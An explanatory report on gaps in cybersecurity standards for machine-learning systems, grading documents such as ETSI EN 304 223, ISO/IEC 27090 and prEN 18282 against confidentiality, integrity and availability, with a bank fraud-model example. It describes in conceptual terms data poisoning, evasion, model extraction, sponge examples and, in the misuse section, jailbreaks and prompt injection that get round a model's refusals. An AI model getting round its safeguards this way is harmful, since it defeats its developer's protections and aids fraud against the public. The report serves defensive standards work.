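# Gaps in cybersecurity standards for machine-learning systems, measured by confidentiality, integrity and availability

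## Machine-learning systems, the three goals of security, and what a standard does

Cybersecurity standards are documents that set out how experts have agreed to protect an organisation, a product or its data against attack. Buyers write them into contracts, auditors work from them, and lawmakers rely on them for technical detail. The most familiar ones apply to any organisation and any software. But machine-learning software gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so attackers can exploit it in ways that don't work on ordinary software. A standardisation gap exists where no published standard protects some property of a machine-learning system as well as users need or the law requires.

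*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) surveyed these gaps for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its cybersecurity article makes some of the gaps a legal matter.

### How a machine-learning system works

A bank that wants to stop fraudulent card payments could have a programmer write rules, such as blocking any large payment from a new device, but fraudsters soon discover the limit. With machine learning, the bank instead collects past payments, labels each one honest or fraudulent, and uses an algorithm to find patterns that distinguish the two.

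Those labelled payments are the training data. The model is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. Fed with the details of a payment x (amount, time, shop, device), it returns a score f(x; w) between 0 and 1, where w stands for the weights and a higher score means more likely fraud. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The algorithm compares the scores with the true labels y and shifts the weights, a little at a time, to bring down the average error over all n payments:

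(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as a score gets further from its label. The weights are learned from the examples, not written by a person, so an attacker who can change the examples can change the function without changing any code. In a large model, nobody can tell from the weights why a particular payment scored 0.93.

The bank uses two more sets of data before deploying the model. In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, validation data are used to tune the settings that training does not fit. One such setting is the threshold above which the bank blocks a payment. Testing data provide an independent check of performance before release.

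Deployment means installing the model in the live payment system. Inference means running the model on a new payment, and the details of that payment are inference data. CEN-CENELEC distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which also includes the data processing, the component that runs the model, and the interfaces to other software.

Fraud changes, so the bank has to update its model. It can train a new model from scratch or fine-tune the existing one, which means continuing its training on more data. Many developers never train from scratch. They download and fine-tune someone else's weights, and inherit whatever those weights contain. Updating can also train a model on its own mistakes. When the model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate, so the model's past decisions affect its future training data.

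Large language models learn in the same general way, but from text instead of payments. Their developers usually add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives along with whatever the user types. The prompt is part of the system's configuration, and attackers may want to read or override it.

A machine-learning model makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with it. Bezombes and colleagues point out that no such system reaches 100% in both precision (here, the share of blocked payments that really were fraud) and recall (the share of all frauds that the bank blocks). Suppose 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and the bank blocks 1,600 payments, 800 of them frauds. Recall is 80% and precision 50%. A lower threshold for blocking would catch more frauds but also block more honest payments. Because some frauds get through even without an attack, the bank can't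 tell from a single missed fraud whether the model made an ordinary mistake or somebody had studied it to get past it.

### Assets and the three goals

An asset is anything that needs protection. Information security aims at three properties of assets, often called the CIA triad. The definitions in prEN 18282 are short:

- Confidentiality: information "is not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes".
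- Integrity: the "property of accuracy and completeness".
- Availability: the "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity".

For the bank, each goal can fail at each stage.

| Stage and asset | Confidentiality fails when | Integrity fails when | Availability fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection: training, validation and testing data | an outsider learns whose payments are in the set | someone slips in payments with false labels | the bank loses the records and cannot retrain |
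| Training and updating: weights, code, hardware | a rival copies the model | someone swaps the weights for altered ones | the training machines go down before an urgent update |
| Deployment: threshold, settings, any system prompt | a fraudster learns the threshold | an insider raises it until nothing triggers a block | the system cannot load its settings |
| Inference: incoming payments, outgoing scores | scores reveal a customer's habits | a fraudster shapes a payment to look honest | a flood of requests holds up every score |

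ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which suits a ledger or a file but is harder to apply to a machine-learning model. A bank can confirm that a file of model weights is intact by comparing its digital fingerprint with a stored one. But a model trained on falsified payments passes that check, because the file is exactly what training produced. Integrity therefore has to extend to the model and its behaviour, which must be accurate, complete and free of tampering.

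Bezombes and colleagues define AI cybersecurity in two ways. The narrow sense covers protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability throughout the system's life, and the broad sense adds trustworthiness characteristics such as data quality, oversight, robustness and traceability. The two overlap in practice. Human oversight, for instance, is meant to catch faults, but it may also be how the bank first notices an attack.

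prEN 18282 takes its definitions of the three goals from ISO/IEC 27000:2018. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) replaced that edition in July 2026, and its foreword describes the new edition as "no longer a terminology document". According to IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), 65 definitions were removed and 12 remain. The three goals are almost certainly among the 12, with their wording unchanged, because the final draft that ISO/IEC put to the vote in April 2026 also had 12 definitions and kept the 2018 wording for all three. prEN 18282 also takes its definition of "attack" from the 2018 edition, but ISO/IEC's final draft does not define the term. That draft also leaves out a note on which one of prEN 18282's notes on risk is based. Both are small corrections, and prEN 18282 is still a draft.

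### What a standard is, and who writes it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce worldwide standards through committees to which national standards bodies send members. Their joint committee on information technology has subcommittees for information security (SC 27) and AI (SC 42). CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, have a joint committee for cybersecurity (JTC 13) and, since June 2021, one for AI (JTC 21). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is the third body that the EU recognises for European standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency, and companies in the US and abroad follow its frameworks voluntarily.

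CEN can adopt ISO standards under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC can adopt IEC standards under the Frankfurt Agreement. The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC must then adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, therefore lists the new ISO/IEC 27000 as EVS-EN ISO/IEC 27000:2026. The prefixes show that the same text is an Estonian, European and international standard.

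Drafts go through comment and voting before publication. The vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 27000 opened in July 2025, the vote on the final draft closed in June 2026, and the standard was published that July. In European numbering, the letters "pr" mark a draft. The cover of prEN 18282 carries a warning that the text may change without notice and "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". A company can use the draft to prepare, but cannot yet claim conformity with a European standard by following it.

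Standards also differ in what they apply to. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its information security as a whole, and ISO/IEC 27002 supplies controls to choose from. An auditor who certifies the bank under ISO/IEC 27001 examines how the bank manages risk, and may never test the fraud model. prEN 18282 applies to a single AI system. Its clauses cover identifying assets, vulnerabilities and threats, choosing and testing measures, and setting acceptance criteria. It does not cover conventional security for servers and networks, so the bank would need both kinds of standard.

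In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks guidance, which it may ignore. Committees choose these verbs carefully. When CEN-CENELEC copied the AI Act's definition of an AI system, it changed "may exhibit adaptiveness" to "can exhibit adaptiveness", because "can" is the verb for a possibility. Annexes are divided in the same way. In prEN 18282, the annex on AI-specific assets is normative, meaning part of the requirements, while the one on organisational controls is informative. If a required technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

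Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets the requirements. Depending on the standard and the law, the maker may do this alone or may need an outside body.

### Why a gap has legal weight in the EU

The European Ombudsman explains that, since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems. Some systems count as high-risk because they are part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, and others because their use is listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The bank's fraud filter would ordinarily not count as high-risk, because Annex III covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The bank could still apply the standard voluntarily.

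The cybersecurity duty stands in paragraph 5 of European Commission's *Article 15*, the official text of the article. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders who try, without authorisation, to change their "use, outputs or performance" through weaknesses in the system. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning, or tampering with the training data;
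- model poisoning, or tampering with ready-made components that go into training;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion: inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list covers the three goals unevenly. Poisoning and evasion attack integrity, and confidentiality has its own entry. Availability has no entry, though the word "performance" in the general duty could cover an attack that severely slows a system. Paragraph 4 of the article deals separately with accidents, including errors, faults and feedback loops. The paragraph containing the list also gives no measure of success. It requires solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a standard has to define what that means for a given system.

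A standard gains legal force in steps. The Commission requests it, CEN and CENELEC draft and publish it, and the Commission then checks it against the Act. If it passes, a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal and it becomes a harmonised standard. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to comply with the law. In practice, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden moves to the authorities to prove that the system falls short.

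The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following the standard is voluntary, but where it doesn't cover a requirement, the provider has to show compliance without relying on it. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps that option open only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover every requirement for high-risk systems. If even one requirement is not covered, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor. The Commission may adopt common specifications itself as a fallback, under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 41*.

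No presumption is available yet for cybersecurity. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

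The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. Its recitals give late standards and late national authorities as the reasons. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

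Makers of high-risk systems can also meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by a second route. A system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, counts as meeting them if it satisfies the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. One condition is that the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the maker still has to establish what that level is.

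## How standards are listed and graded against the three goals

Finding the gaps means comparing standards with goals, one pair at a time. The result is a table with a row for each standard, a column each for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and in every cell a grade for what the standard demands. Building it takes six steps:

1. Choose the standards bodies that count.
2. List their documents, with the type and status of each.
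3. List the known attacks under each goal.
4. Read each document for what it demands against each attack.
5. Grade the demand.
6. Look for cells that are empty, or graded too low for the purpose.

Bezombes and colleagues did much of this for ENISA in 2023, but they gave their assessments in prose and published no table of standards against the three goals. Their closest equivalent is a short list that links ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 to all three goals, and ISO 9001, a quality management standard, mainly to integrity and availability.

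### Which documents count

ENISA wanted the survey to help prepare for the AI Act, so the survey mainly covers standards that could become harmonised. These come from ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The survey includes only a few lines on NIST, the engineering associations IEEE and SAE, and the large software vendors.

The choice makes sense for a law that relies on European standards, but it leaves out the sources of much of the technical knowledge. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) lists related publications under most of its 13 principles. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open online guide to AI threats, appears under ten of them, while ISO/IEC 27001 appears under one.

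Listing documents is also much easier than reading them. The ENISA survey cites an inventory by StandICT, a European project that tracks IT standards. It held more than 250 documents on AI, and ENISA thought many others were missing. ENISA found it almost impossible to see the contents, especially of drafts, so it could judge relevance and maturity only by title. Access is still uneven. ETSI puts its standards online as PDFs that anyone can download, while the German standards institute DIN charges at least €149.80 for the CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission in November 2026 for more openness in the process.

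The lists in the annexes to the ENISA survey give readers little information. One has 27 entries from the ISO 27000 series, five of which are only amendments or corrections. Two others mark which of ten requirements in the draft AI Act each document is relevant to, one for 14 documents in CEN-CENELEC's programme and the other for 21 in ETSI's. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, is marked as relevant to all ten, including cybersecurity, yet a company could adopt every definition in it without protecting anything. The ETSI annex omits all five reports that ETSI's own group on AI security had published by then, although the main text lists them.

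### The AI-specific documents in December 2026

ENISA thought it was too early to judge ISO/IEC 27090, which was at the preparatory stage when ENISA's survey was published. More standards have appeared since then.

ETSI first issued EN 304 223 as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw anything that conflicted. It is not a harmonised standard. Its principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most name the parties responsible, whether developers who build or adapt a model, operators who run it, or data custodians who control its data.

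The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 have at least one "shall" and 23 have only "should". A company therefore has to meet about two-thirds of the provisions before it can claim conformity. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind the standard, undersells it when he refers to "clear, practical guidance" in Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*.

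The worldwide counterpart is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). It was published on 14 October 2026 and contains only guidance. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the firm IsecT, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, each with about a page on the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and assets. The 2023 working title had "threats and failures" where the published title has "threats and compromises". The change fits the content, because IsecT finds that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks and largely leaves out bugs, power problems and insiders.

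ISO/IEC 27091, *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection*, is a companion on privacy. It is also guidance, and it reached the final-draft stage on 13 July 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, a commentary on an earlier draft, lists the attacks that draft discusses, including the extraction of training data and membership inference (working out whether a particular person's record was in the training set). Data accuracy, service resilience and incident handling are largely or wholly outside the standard's scope, so it can fill cells under confidentiality but few under integrity or availability.

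prEN 18282 is the only one of these documents written to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry, the round of national comments and voting, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue. The German comment period ended on 15 July. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but that entry dates from before the comments closed. StandICT's entry still shows a draft and gives no result for the enquiry.

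The result matters more than usual because CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The decision covers the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, so it should apply to prEN 18282. If a reviewer pointed out a missing threat in the summer of 2026, the first edition may well be published without covering it.

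The list also includes a taxonomy and an early-stage extension to an existing standard. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), numbered AI 100-2 E2025, names and classifies attacks and describes known mitigations. Nobody can claim conformity with it, but it supplies vocabulary for the third step. ISO/IEC 15408 sets the criteria laboratories use to evaluate the security of individual IT products. In March 2026, the working group responsible for it, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), asked for a first working draft of an extension covering AI functions.

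| Document | Type | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements, with some guidance | Baseline security of AI models and systems | Published December 2025, not harmonised |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Attacks on AI systems, their detection and mitigation | Published October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Guidance | Privacy risks of AI systems and models | Final draft registered July 2026 |
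| prEN 18282 | Draft requirements | AI-specific security of high-risk systems | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | Taxonomy | Names and classes of attacks and mitigations | Published March 2025 |
| ISO/IEC project 26160 | Planned evaluation criteria | Evaluation of AI functions in IT products | First working draft due June 2026 |

Some of the people who described the gaps are also writing the standards meant to close them. Two of the ENISA survey's three authors were Cadzow and Patrick Bezombes, whom StandICT lists as a convenor for the CEN-CENELEC draft. The survey is therefore well informed, but it isn't an independent audit of the standards that followed.

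### Sorting attacks under the goals

ENISA's list of attacks draws on a white paper by the German Federal Office for Information Security and an earlier ENISA report. It has two entries under confidentiality, oracle attacks and model disclosure. In an oracle attack, somebody sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs to learn about the model or its training data. Model disclosure is a leak of the weights through human error or a careless supplier. Under integrity, the list has evasion and poisoning. Under availability, it has denial of service, through either badly formatted input or a "sponge example", an input built to use up computing time.

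An attack can fall under more than one goal. A fraudster who sends test payments to the bank's fraud filter and notes the scores is attacking confidentiality. If the fraudster then uses those notes to shape a payment that gets through, integrity has failed as well. Poisoning can also defeat availability if it ruins the filter so badly that the bank has to switch it off. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, so poisoning can appear under more than one objective. A coverage table can likewise list an attack under every goal that it can defeat.

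CEN-CENELEC organised the clause on measures in prEN 18282 differently, as a grid of the five threats from Article 15(5) against five kinds of action (prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control), followed by a subclause on generative AI. This makes the draft easy to check against the law, but it also repeats the law's omission of availability. The clause has no heading for availability, although the draft counts a loss of availability as a cybersecurity incident.

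### The coverage grade

The coverage grade distinguishes a standard that only mentions poisoning from one that requires a company to defend against it, which a cross in a table can't do. The scale was made for this reference, and no standards body uses it. The right-hand column gives invented examples about false labels in the bank's training data.

| Grade | What the document contains | Example |
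|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the threat | – |
| 1 | The threat, named | "Attackers may insert false labels." |
| 2 | Guidance | "The bank should check where labels come from." |
| 3 | A requirement | "The bank shall check where labels come from." |
| 4 | A requirement with a test method and a pass mark | "With 1% of labels falsified, recall shall fall by no more than two percentage points." |

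Each grade measures how one document treats one threat. If several provisions address that threat, the strongest one sets the grade. Guidance can't score above 2, however good it is, and this limit applies to ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091. A heading alone scores 1, because it shows only that the committee named the threat. Grades for drafts are provisional.

The scale measures what a standard obliges a company to do if it claims conformity, not how useful the text is to someone building a defence. This limits the grade ISO/IEC 27090 can receive, even though it has about a page on each threat and an engineer would learn more from it than from ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2. That provision covers several threats in one sentence, which requires developers and operators to make systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It doesn't describe how to do this, but it creates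 an obligation and the ISO/IEC text does not.

Whether a standard leaves a gap depends on who is using it. A company that wants advice on protecting its own model may find a grade 2 standard sufficient. A maker who must show an assessor that a high-risk system resists poisoning needs at least grade 3, and if the standard sets no pass mark, the maker and assessor can still disagree about whether the system is good enough.

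A grader has to look for a description of the attack, whatever name the standard uses. Bezombes and colleagues point out that quality standards use the term "data manipulation" where AI specialists say "data poisoning", so a search for the second term would give grade 0 to a standard that deals with the problem. It is just as easy to credit a standard that doesn't address the attack. A note in prEN 18282 links data poisoning to "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761, but the definition it quotes covers "any processing of the data other than a movement" in or out of a process or storage, which would include calculating a customer's average payment.

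### Grading one provision

Provision 5.2.2-2 of EN 304 223 shows how much a grade can depend on how a standard is read. It requires developers who offer outsiders an API, an interface through which other software can send requests to the model, to "apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". ETSI gives the example of limiting the rate of access to make it harder for an attacker to "reverse engineer or overwhelm defences to rapidly poison a model".

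Suppose the bank sells its fraud scores to online shops through an API, and a rival needs 500,000 scored payments to train a copy of the model. Collecting them would take 50 hours at 10,000 requests an hour, but 500 days with a limit of 1,000 requests a day. The limit therefore protects confidentiality. It also protects integrity if the bank retrains its model on the payments that shops submit, because an attacker can submit fewer false ones before the next update. ETSI names both dangers and uses "shall", so the provision gets grade 3 for reverse engineering and for poisoning through the API.

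The provision is harder to grade for availability. A limit on requests will also hold back somebody who wants to swamp the service, but ETSI doesn't give that as a purpose. The word "overwhelm" refers to overwhelming defences in order to poison the model. A limit on the number of requests is also not well suited to preventing exhaustion. If a sponge example takes 200 times as much computing as an ordinary input, 1,000 of them use as much computing as 200,000 ordinary requests, and the attacker never exceeds the limit. The provision gets grade 0 for exhaustion.

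Availability gets a zero here because the grade counts only threats that the text names or describes. A more generous grader could give availability a 3 too, since a flood of requests is an attack "via the API" and so falls under the general duty. That reading is reasonable for conformity, and a careful developer would follow it. But if general duties counted for every threat they might include, a single sentence requiring "appropriate security" would earn 3s across the whole table and hide every gap. EN 304 223 has other provisions that bear on availability, including the duty to withstand system failure, so this zero is not a grade for the standard as a whole.

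The provision also has limits under the two goals where it does well. It applies to developers who offer an API to outside customers or collaborators, so it doesn't cover a bank that uses the model only in its own payment system. The rate limit is only an example, and developers can choose another control. The provision can't receive grade 4 because ETSI doesn't specify how many requests are too many or how poor a stolen copy has to be. ETSI TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate systems against the standard, but EN 304 223 lists it among references not required for conformance. ETSI recommends ("should") but doesn't require ("shall") that developers check whether outputs allow users to reverse engineer the model.

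### Other ways to measure a gap

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) audited three documents to quantify gaps in them. These were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data-protection regulator's toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The paper identified 136 concerns across the three and scored them with four indices, including one for the severity of the risk and one for the share of serious concerns left unresolved. NIST's framework did not address about 69% of the risks the paper identified, and the UK toolkit left 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved.

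These figures can't be applied to the standards listed here, because none of the three documents is a technical security standard. Percentages of this kind also depend on how finely the auditor divides the concerns. Splitting one unaddressed concern about poisoning into four makes the same document look worse. But the method has an advantage over the coverage grade, which ignores severity. Under that grade, an empty cell for a rare and harmless attack looks the same as one for an attack that happens every week, so the reader has to judge how serious each gap is.

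European standards also come with a legal gap analysis. Annex ZA of prEN 18282 relates the draft to the AI Act requirements it aims to cover. For a maker who wants a presumption of conformity, this may be the most important table in the document. But it can't reveal threats that the Act doesn't mention, so this report also grades standards against the three goals.

### Accidents and misuse

The three goals are broader than the AI-specific standards in one respect, because they cover accidents as well as attacks. A power cut that stops the fraud filter is a failure of availability, and a programming error that corrupts the weights is a failure of integrity. The AI-specific standards concentrate on attackers. prEN 18282 defines the cybersecurity of AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", and ISO/IEC 27090 is mostly about deliberate attacks. A good grade for poisoning therefore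 doesn't show that a standard covers bad data added to the training set by mistake.

The goals are also too narrow, because a system can meet all three and still be used to harm people. A fraudster could ask a language model to write a polite email from a bank, send it to 10,000 people, and take money from those who believe it. The model has revealed nothing secret, nobody has tampered with it, and it is running normally.

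Part of this problem can be treated as a matter of integrity. Many developers train or configure their models to refuse such requests, but a fraudster may get round the refusal with a specially worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. If integrity includes a model's behaviour, a jailbreak violates it, because the model then behaves in a way that its developer tried to prevent. The definition of direct prompt injection in prEN 18282 supports this reading, since it covers crafted instructions that influence a system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". For generative AI, NIST instead adds a fourth objective, misuse enablement, to the three that correspond roughly to the triad. Misuse enablement means circumventing restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

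Neither solution addresses fraudsters whose requests look innocent and so need no jailbreak. Bezombes and colleagues treat malicious use of AI as a separate subject and exclude it from their survey. ISO/IEC 27090 also excludes it. ISO27001security criticizes the standard for addressing threats that concern an AI system's owner but not those that concern the people the system is used against.

There is a fair argument for drawing the line there. A security standard protects assets against people who have no right to them, and the fraudster may be a paying customer with every right to use the model. Which uses to forbid is a matter of law and company policy, in which an information-security auditor has no special competence. But a buyer who sees that a system conforms to an AI security standard could easily assume that it is hard to misuse. The workable approach to grading is to count jailbreaks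 under integrity and leave misuse that breaks no restriction ungraded, so that high marks do not seem to cover something nobody checked.

If there were a column for misuse, EN 304 223 would score 2 in it. Provision 5.1.4-5 advises developers and operators to tell users which uses are prohibited. This may help an honest user who is unsure of the rules, but it is unlikely to stop a fraudster.

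## What general information-security and quality standards already cover

A bank that deploys a fraud model may already hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, and its software teams may follow ISO 9001 for quality. Neither standard was written for machine learning, but Bezombes and colleagues argue that such standards already cover much of machine-learning security. They reason that AI has its peculiarities but is essentially software, so "what is applicable to software can be applied to AI". However, they say this requires guidance on how to apply the general standards to AI systems.

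The argument has some support because attackers take the easiest way in. A rival could spend 50 hours collecting scores to copy the fraud model, or use a stolen administrator's password to download the weights in minutes. Bezombes and colleagues note that attacks not specific to AI could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability even more severely.

### What each standard contributes

ISO/IEC 27001 is based on risk assessment. An organization decides which parts of its business to include, lists how their information could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, and chooses how to treat each risk. It then compares its choices with the 93 controls in an annex and must justify leaving any out. ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to implement these controls. The ENISA survey links both standards to confidentiality, integrity and availability because the risk assessment starts from all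 three.

ISO/IEC 27001 allows the bank to list poisoned training data among its risks but does not prompt it to do so. A bank may therefore be certified whether it has assessed the threat or never heard of it.

The general standards also cover some risks that AI-specific standards leave out. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), technical specification TS 27103, shows how to build a security programme from existing standards. According to its introduction, cybersecurity approaches can end up focusing on external threats, whereas information security considers both internal and external risks. ISO/IEC 27001 therefore covers risks such as a disgruntled employee or a failed power supply, both of which ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out.

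ISO 9001 requires a company to define its processes, check what its suppliers deliver, control changes and deal with faulty output. Bezombes and colleagues consider it especially relevant to integrity, because managing data quality also helps protect against poisoning. They list availability too but give no example. Presumably a bank that tests its changes and plans its maintenance has fewer outages. They also report a view from the European committees that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI across an organisation, may need to be complemented by ISO 9001 to cover data quality properly.

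Bezombes and colleagues' main example is data poisoning, which quality standards already address as data manipulation. Guidance linking the two is missing, and could be provided in a separate document or an update to the standard. They also want standards bodies to agree on what counts as AI, since a company can't apply a standard consistently if it can't tell which systems the standard covers.

They claim only that standards on data manipulation deal with poisoning "at least to some extent". Suppose an insider opens the bank's database and relabels 1,000 frauds as honest payments. Access controls, change logs and checksums are designed to prevent or expose this. But a gang could instead use stolen cards to make 1,000 payments too small for the cardholders to notice. Nobody disputes the payments, so the bank labels them honest and trains its model on them. A control that looks for altered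 records finds none, because every record is as the bank received it.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Bezombes and colleagues list several limits to their argument. One is that companies comply with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 as organisations, while attacks depend on the particular system. The bank chooses which parts of its organisation the certificate covers. If it covers only the payments department and the data scientists work elsewhere, the auditor may never meet the people who train the fraud model. Even if the certificate covers their work, the auditor doesn't have to test the model.

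Annual audits are also less suited to systems that learn continuously, because the model may change between visits as it retrains on data from its own operation. The ENISA survey concludes that, for high-risk uses, such systems would need continuous data checks, monitoring and risk assessment, and even continuous certification where a certificate is necessary. In 2023, researchers were still working out how to do this.

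Another limit is that nobody can inspect a large model the way a programmer inspects code. A tester can check the rule "block any payment above €500 from a new device" at its boundary with four tests, trying €500.00 and €500.01 from both a new and an old device. A model with 30 inputs, each with only ten possible values, has 10³⁰ input combinations, which would take about 30 trillion years to try at a billion tests a second. Ordinary software also has more combinations than testers can try, but they can read the code to find the boundaries. They can't do that with a machine-learning model, and a small change in its input can change the output a great deal.

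Machine-learning systems are also harder to repair than conventional software. The draft NIST *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) points out that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code but may have to retrain a faulty model, without being sure that this removes the fault.

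The bank can apply ISO 9001 even though it can't read its model, because it can still record who supplied the data, who approved the release and which tests preceded it. This kind of quality management governs the process around the model. It makes some errors less likely and helps the bank investigate afterwards, but it can't establish how the model will behave on a payment that nobody has tested.

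The third limit is that guidance written only for software leaves out the hardware an AI system runs on. Hardware added for safety can also change the risks. Bezombes and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a supervising system that switches it off under abnormal conditions. This protects passengers if an attacker has taken control, but an attacker who can imitate abnormal conditions may be able to stop the car.

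### Analysing one system at a time

Because so much depends on the application, Bezombes and colleagues recommend two general methods for assessing a specific system. One is ETSI TS 102 165-1, a method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks. The analyst defines the system and its security objectives, lists its assets, and works out which weaknesses an attacker could use against each one. The analyst then estimates how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. Likelihood depends partly on the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs.

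Suppose the bank rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. Probing the fraud filter with small online purchases takes little skill and anybody can do it, so it might get 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, a risk of 6. Theft of the weights by one of three trusted engineers might get 1 for likelihood and 3 for impact, a risk of 3. The bank would deal with probing first, then recalculate the risk to see whether its countermeasures had reduced it enough. This procedure doesn't depend on how the software works, so an analyst can use it for machine learning.

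The numbers are hard to find. To rate the impact of poisoning, the bank has to know how far recall would fall if, say, 1% of its labels were false, which it can learn only by experiment. ETSI was revising the method to include AI when the ENISA survey appeared.

ISO/IEC 15408, better known as the Common Criteria, applies to products. The maker writes a document called a security target, which lists the product's assets, the threats to them, assumptions about its surroundings, and the security functions that counter the threats. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. For a common type of product, buyers or an industry group can write a shared template called a protection profile, so that competing products must meet the same requirements.

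An ISO/IEC 15408 evaluation examines the product itself, which an ISO/IEC 27001 audit does not. However, it covers only the threats listed in the product's security target. If the maker of a fraud filter lists password theft but omits data poisoning, the filter can pass without any test of its training data. A protection profile for fraud filters could require makers to include poisoning, provided that whoever wrote the profile knew how a laboratory should test for it. The planned extension for AI functions suggests that the working group behind ISO/IEC 15408 doesn't consider the existing criteria sufficient.

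### Two ways to divide the work

The European documents written since 2023 differ in how they treat the general standards. ETSI bases EN 304 223 on the differences between AI and traditional software, such as exposure to data poisoning and to instructions hidden in a model's input, but also includes many familiar security duties, such as keeping an inventory of assets, installing updates and logging activity. A developer can therefore start with EN 304 223 alone, though companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will find some duplication.

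CEN-CENELEC instead assumes that companies handle conventional security by other means, and limits prEN 18282 to what is specific to AI. This fits ENISA's argument, because if AI is mostly software, general standards can cover the software and a shorter AI standard can cover the rest.

A weakness can go unaddressed when the IT department and the data scientists follow different standards. For example, an intruder might enter a bank's training server through an unpatched program and replace the model's weights, using a conventional route to damage an asset specific to AI. The IT department, following ISO/IEC 27002, may rank that server low because it handles no live payments. The data scientists, following prEN 18282, may assume that the IT department has secured it. The maker of a high-risk system has to make sure someone checks for gaps between the two sets of measures, because the general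 duty in Article 15 of the AI Act isn't limited to AI-specific weaknesses.

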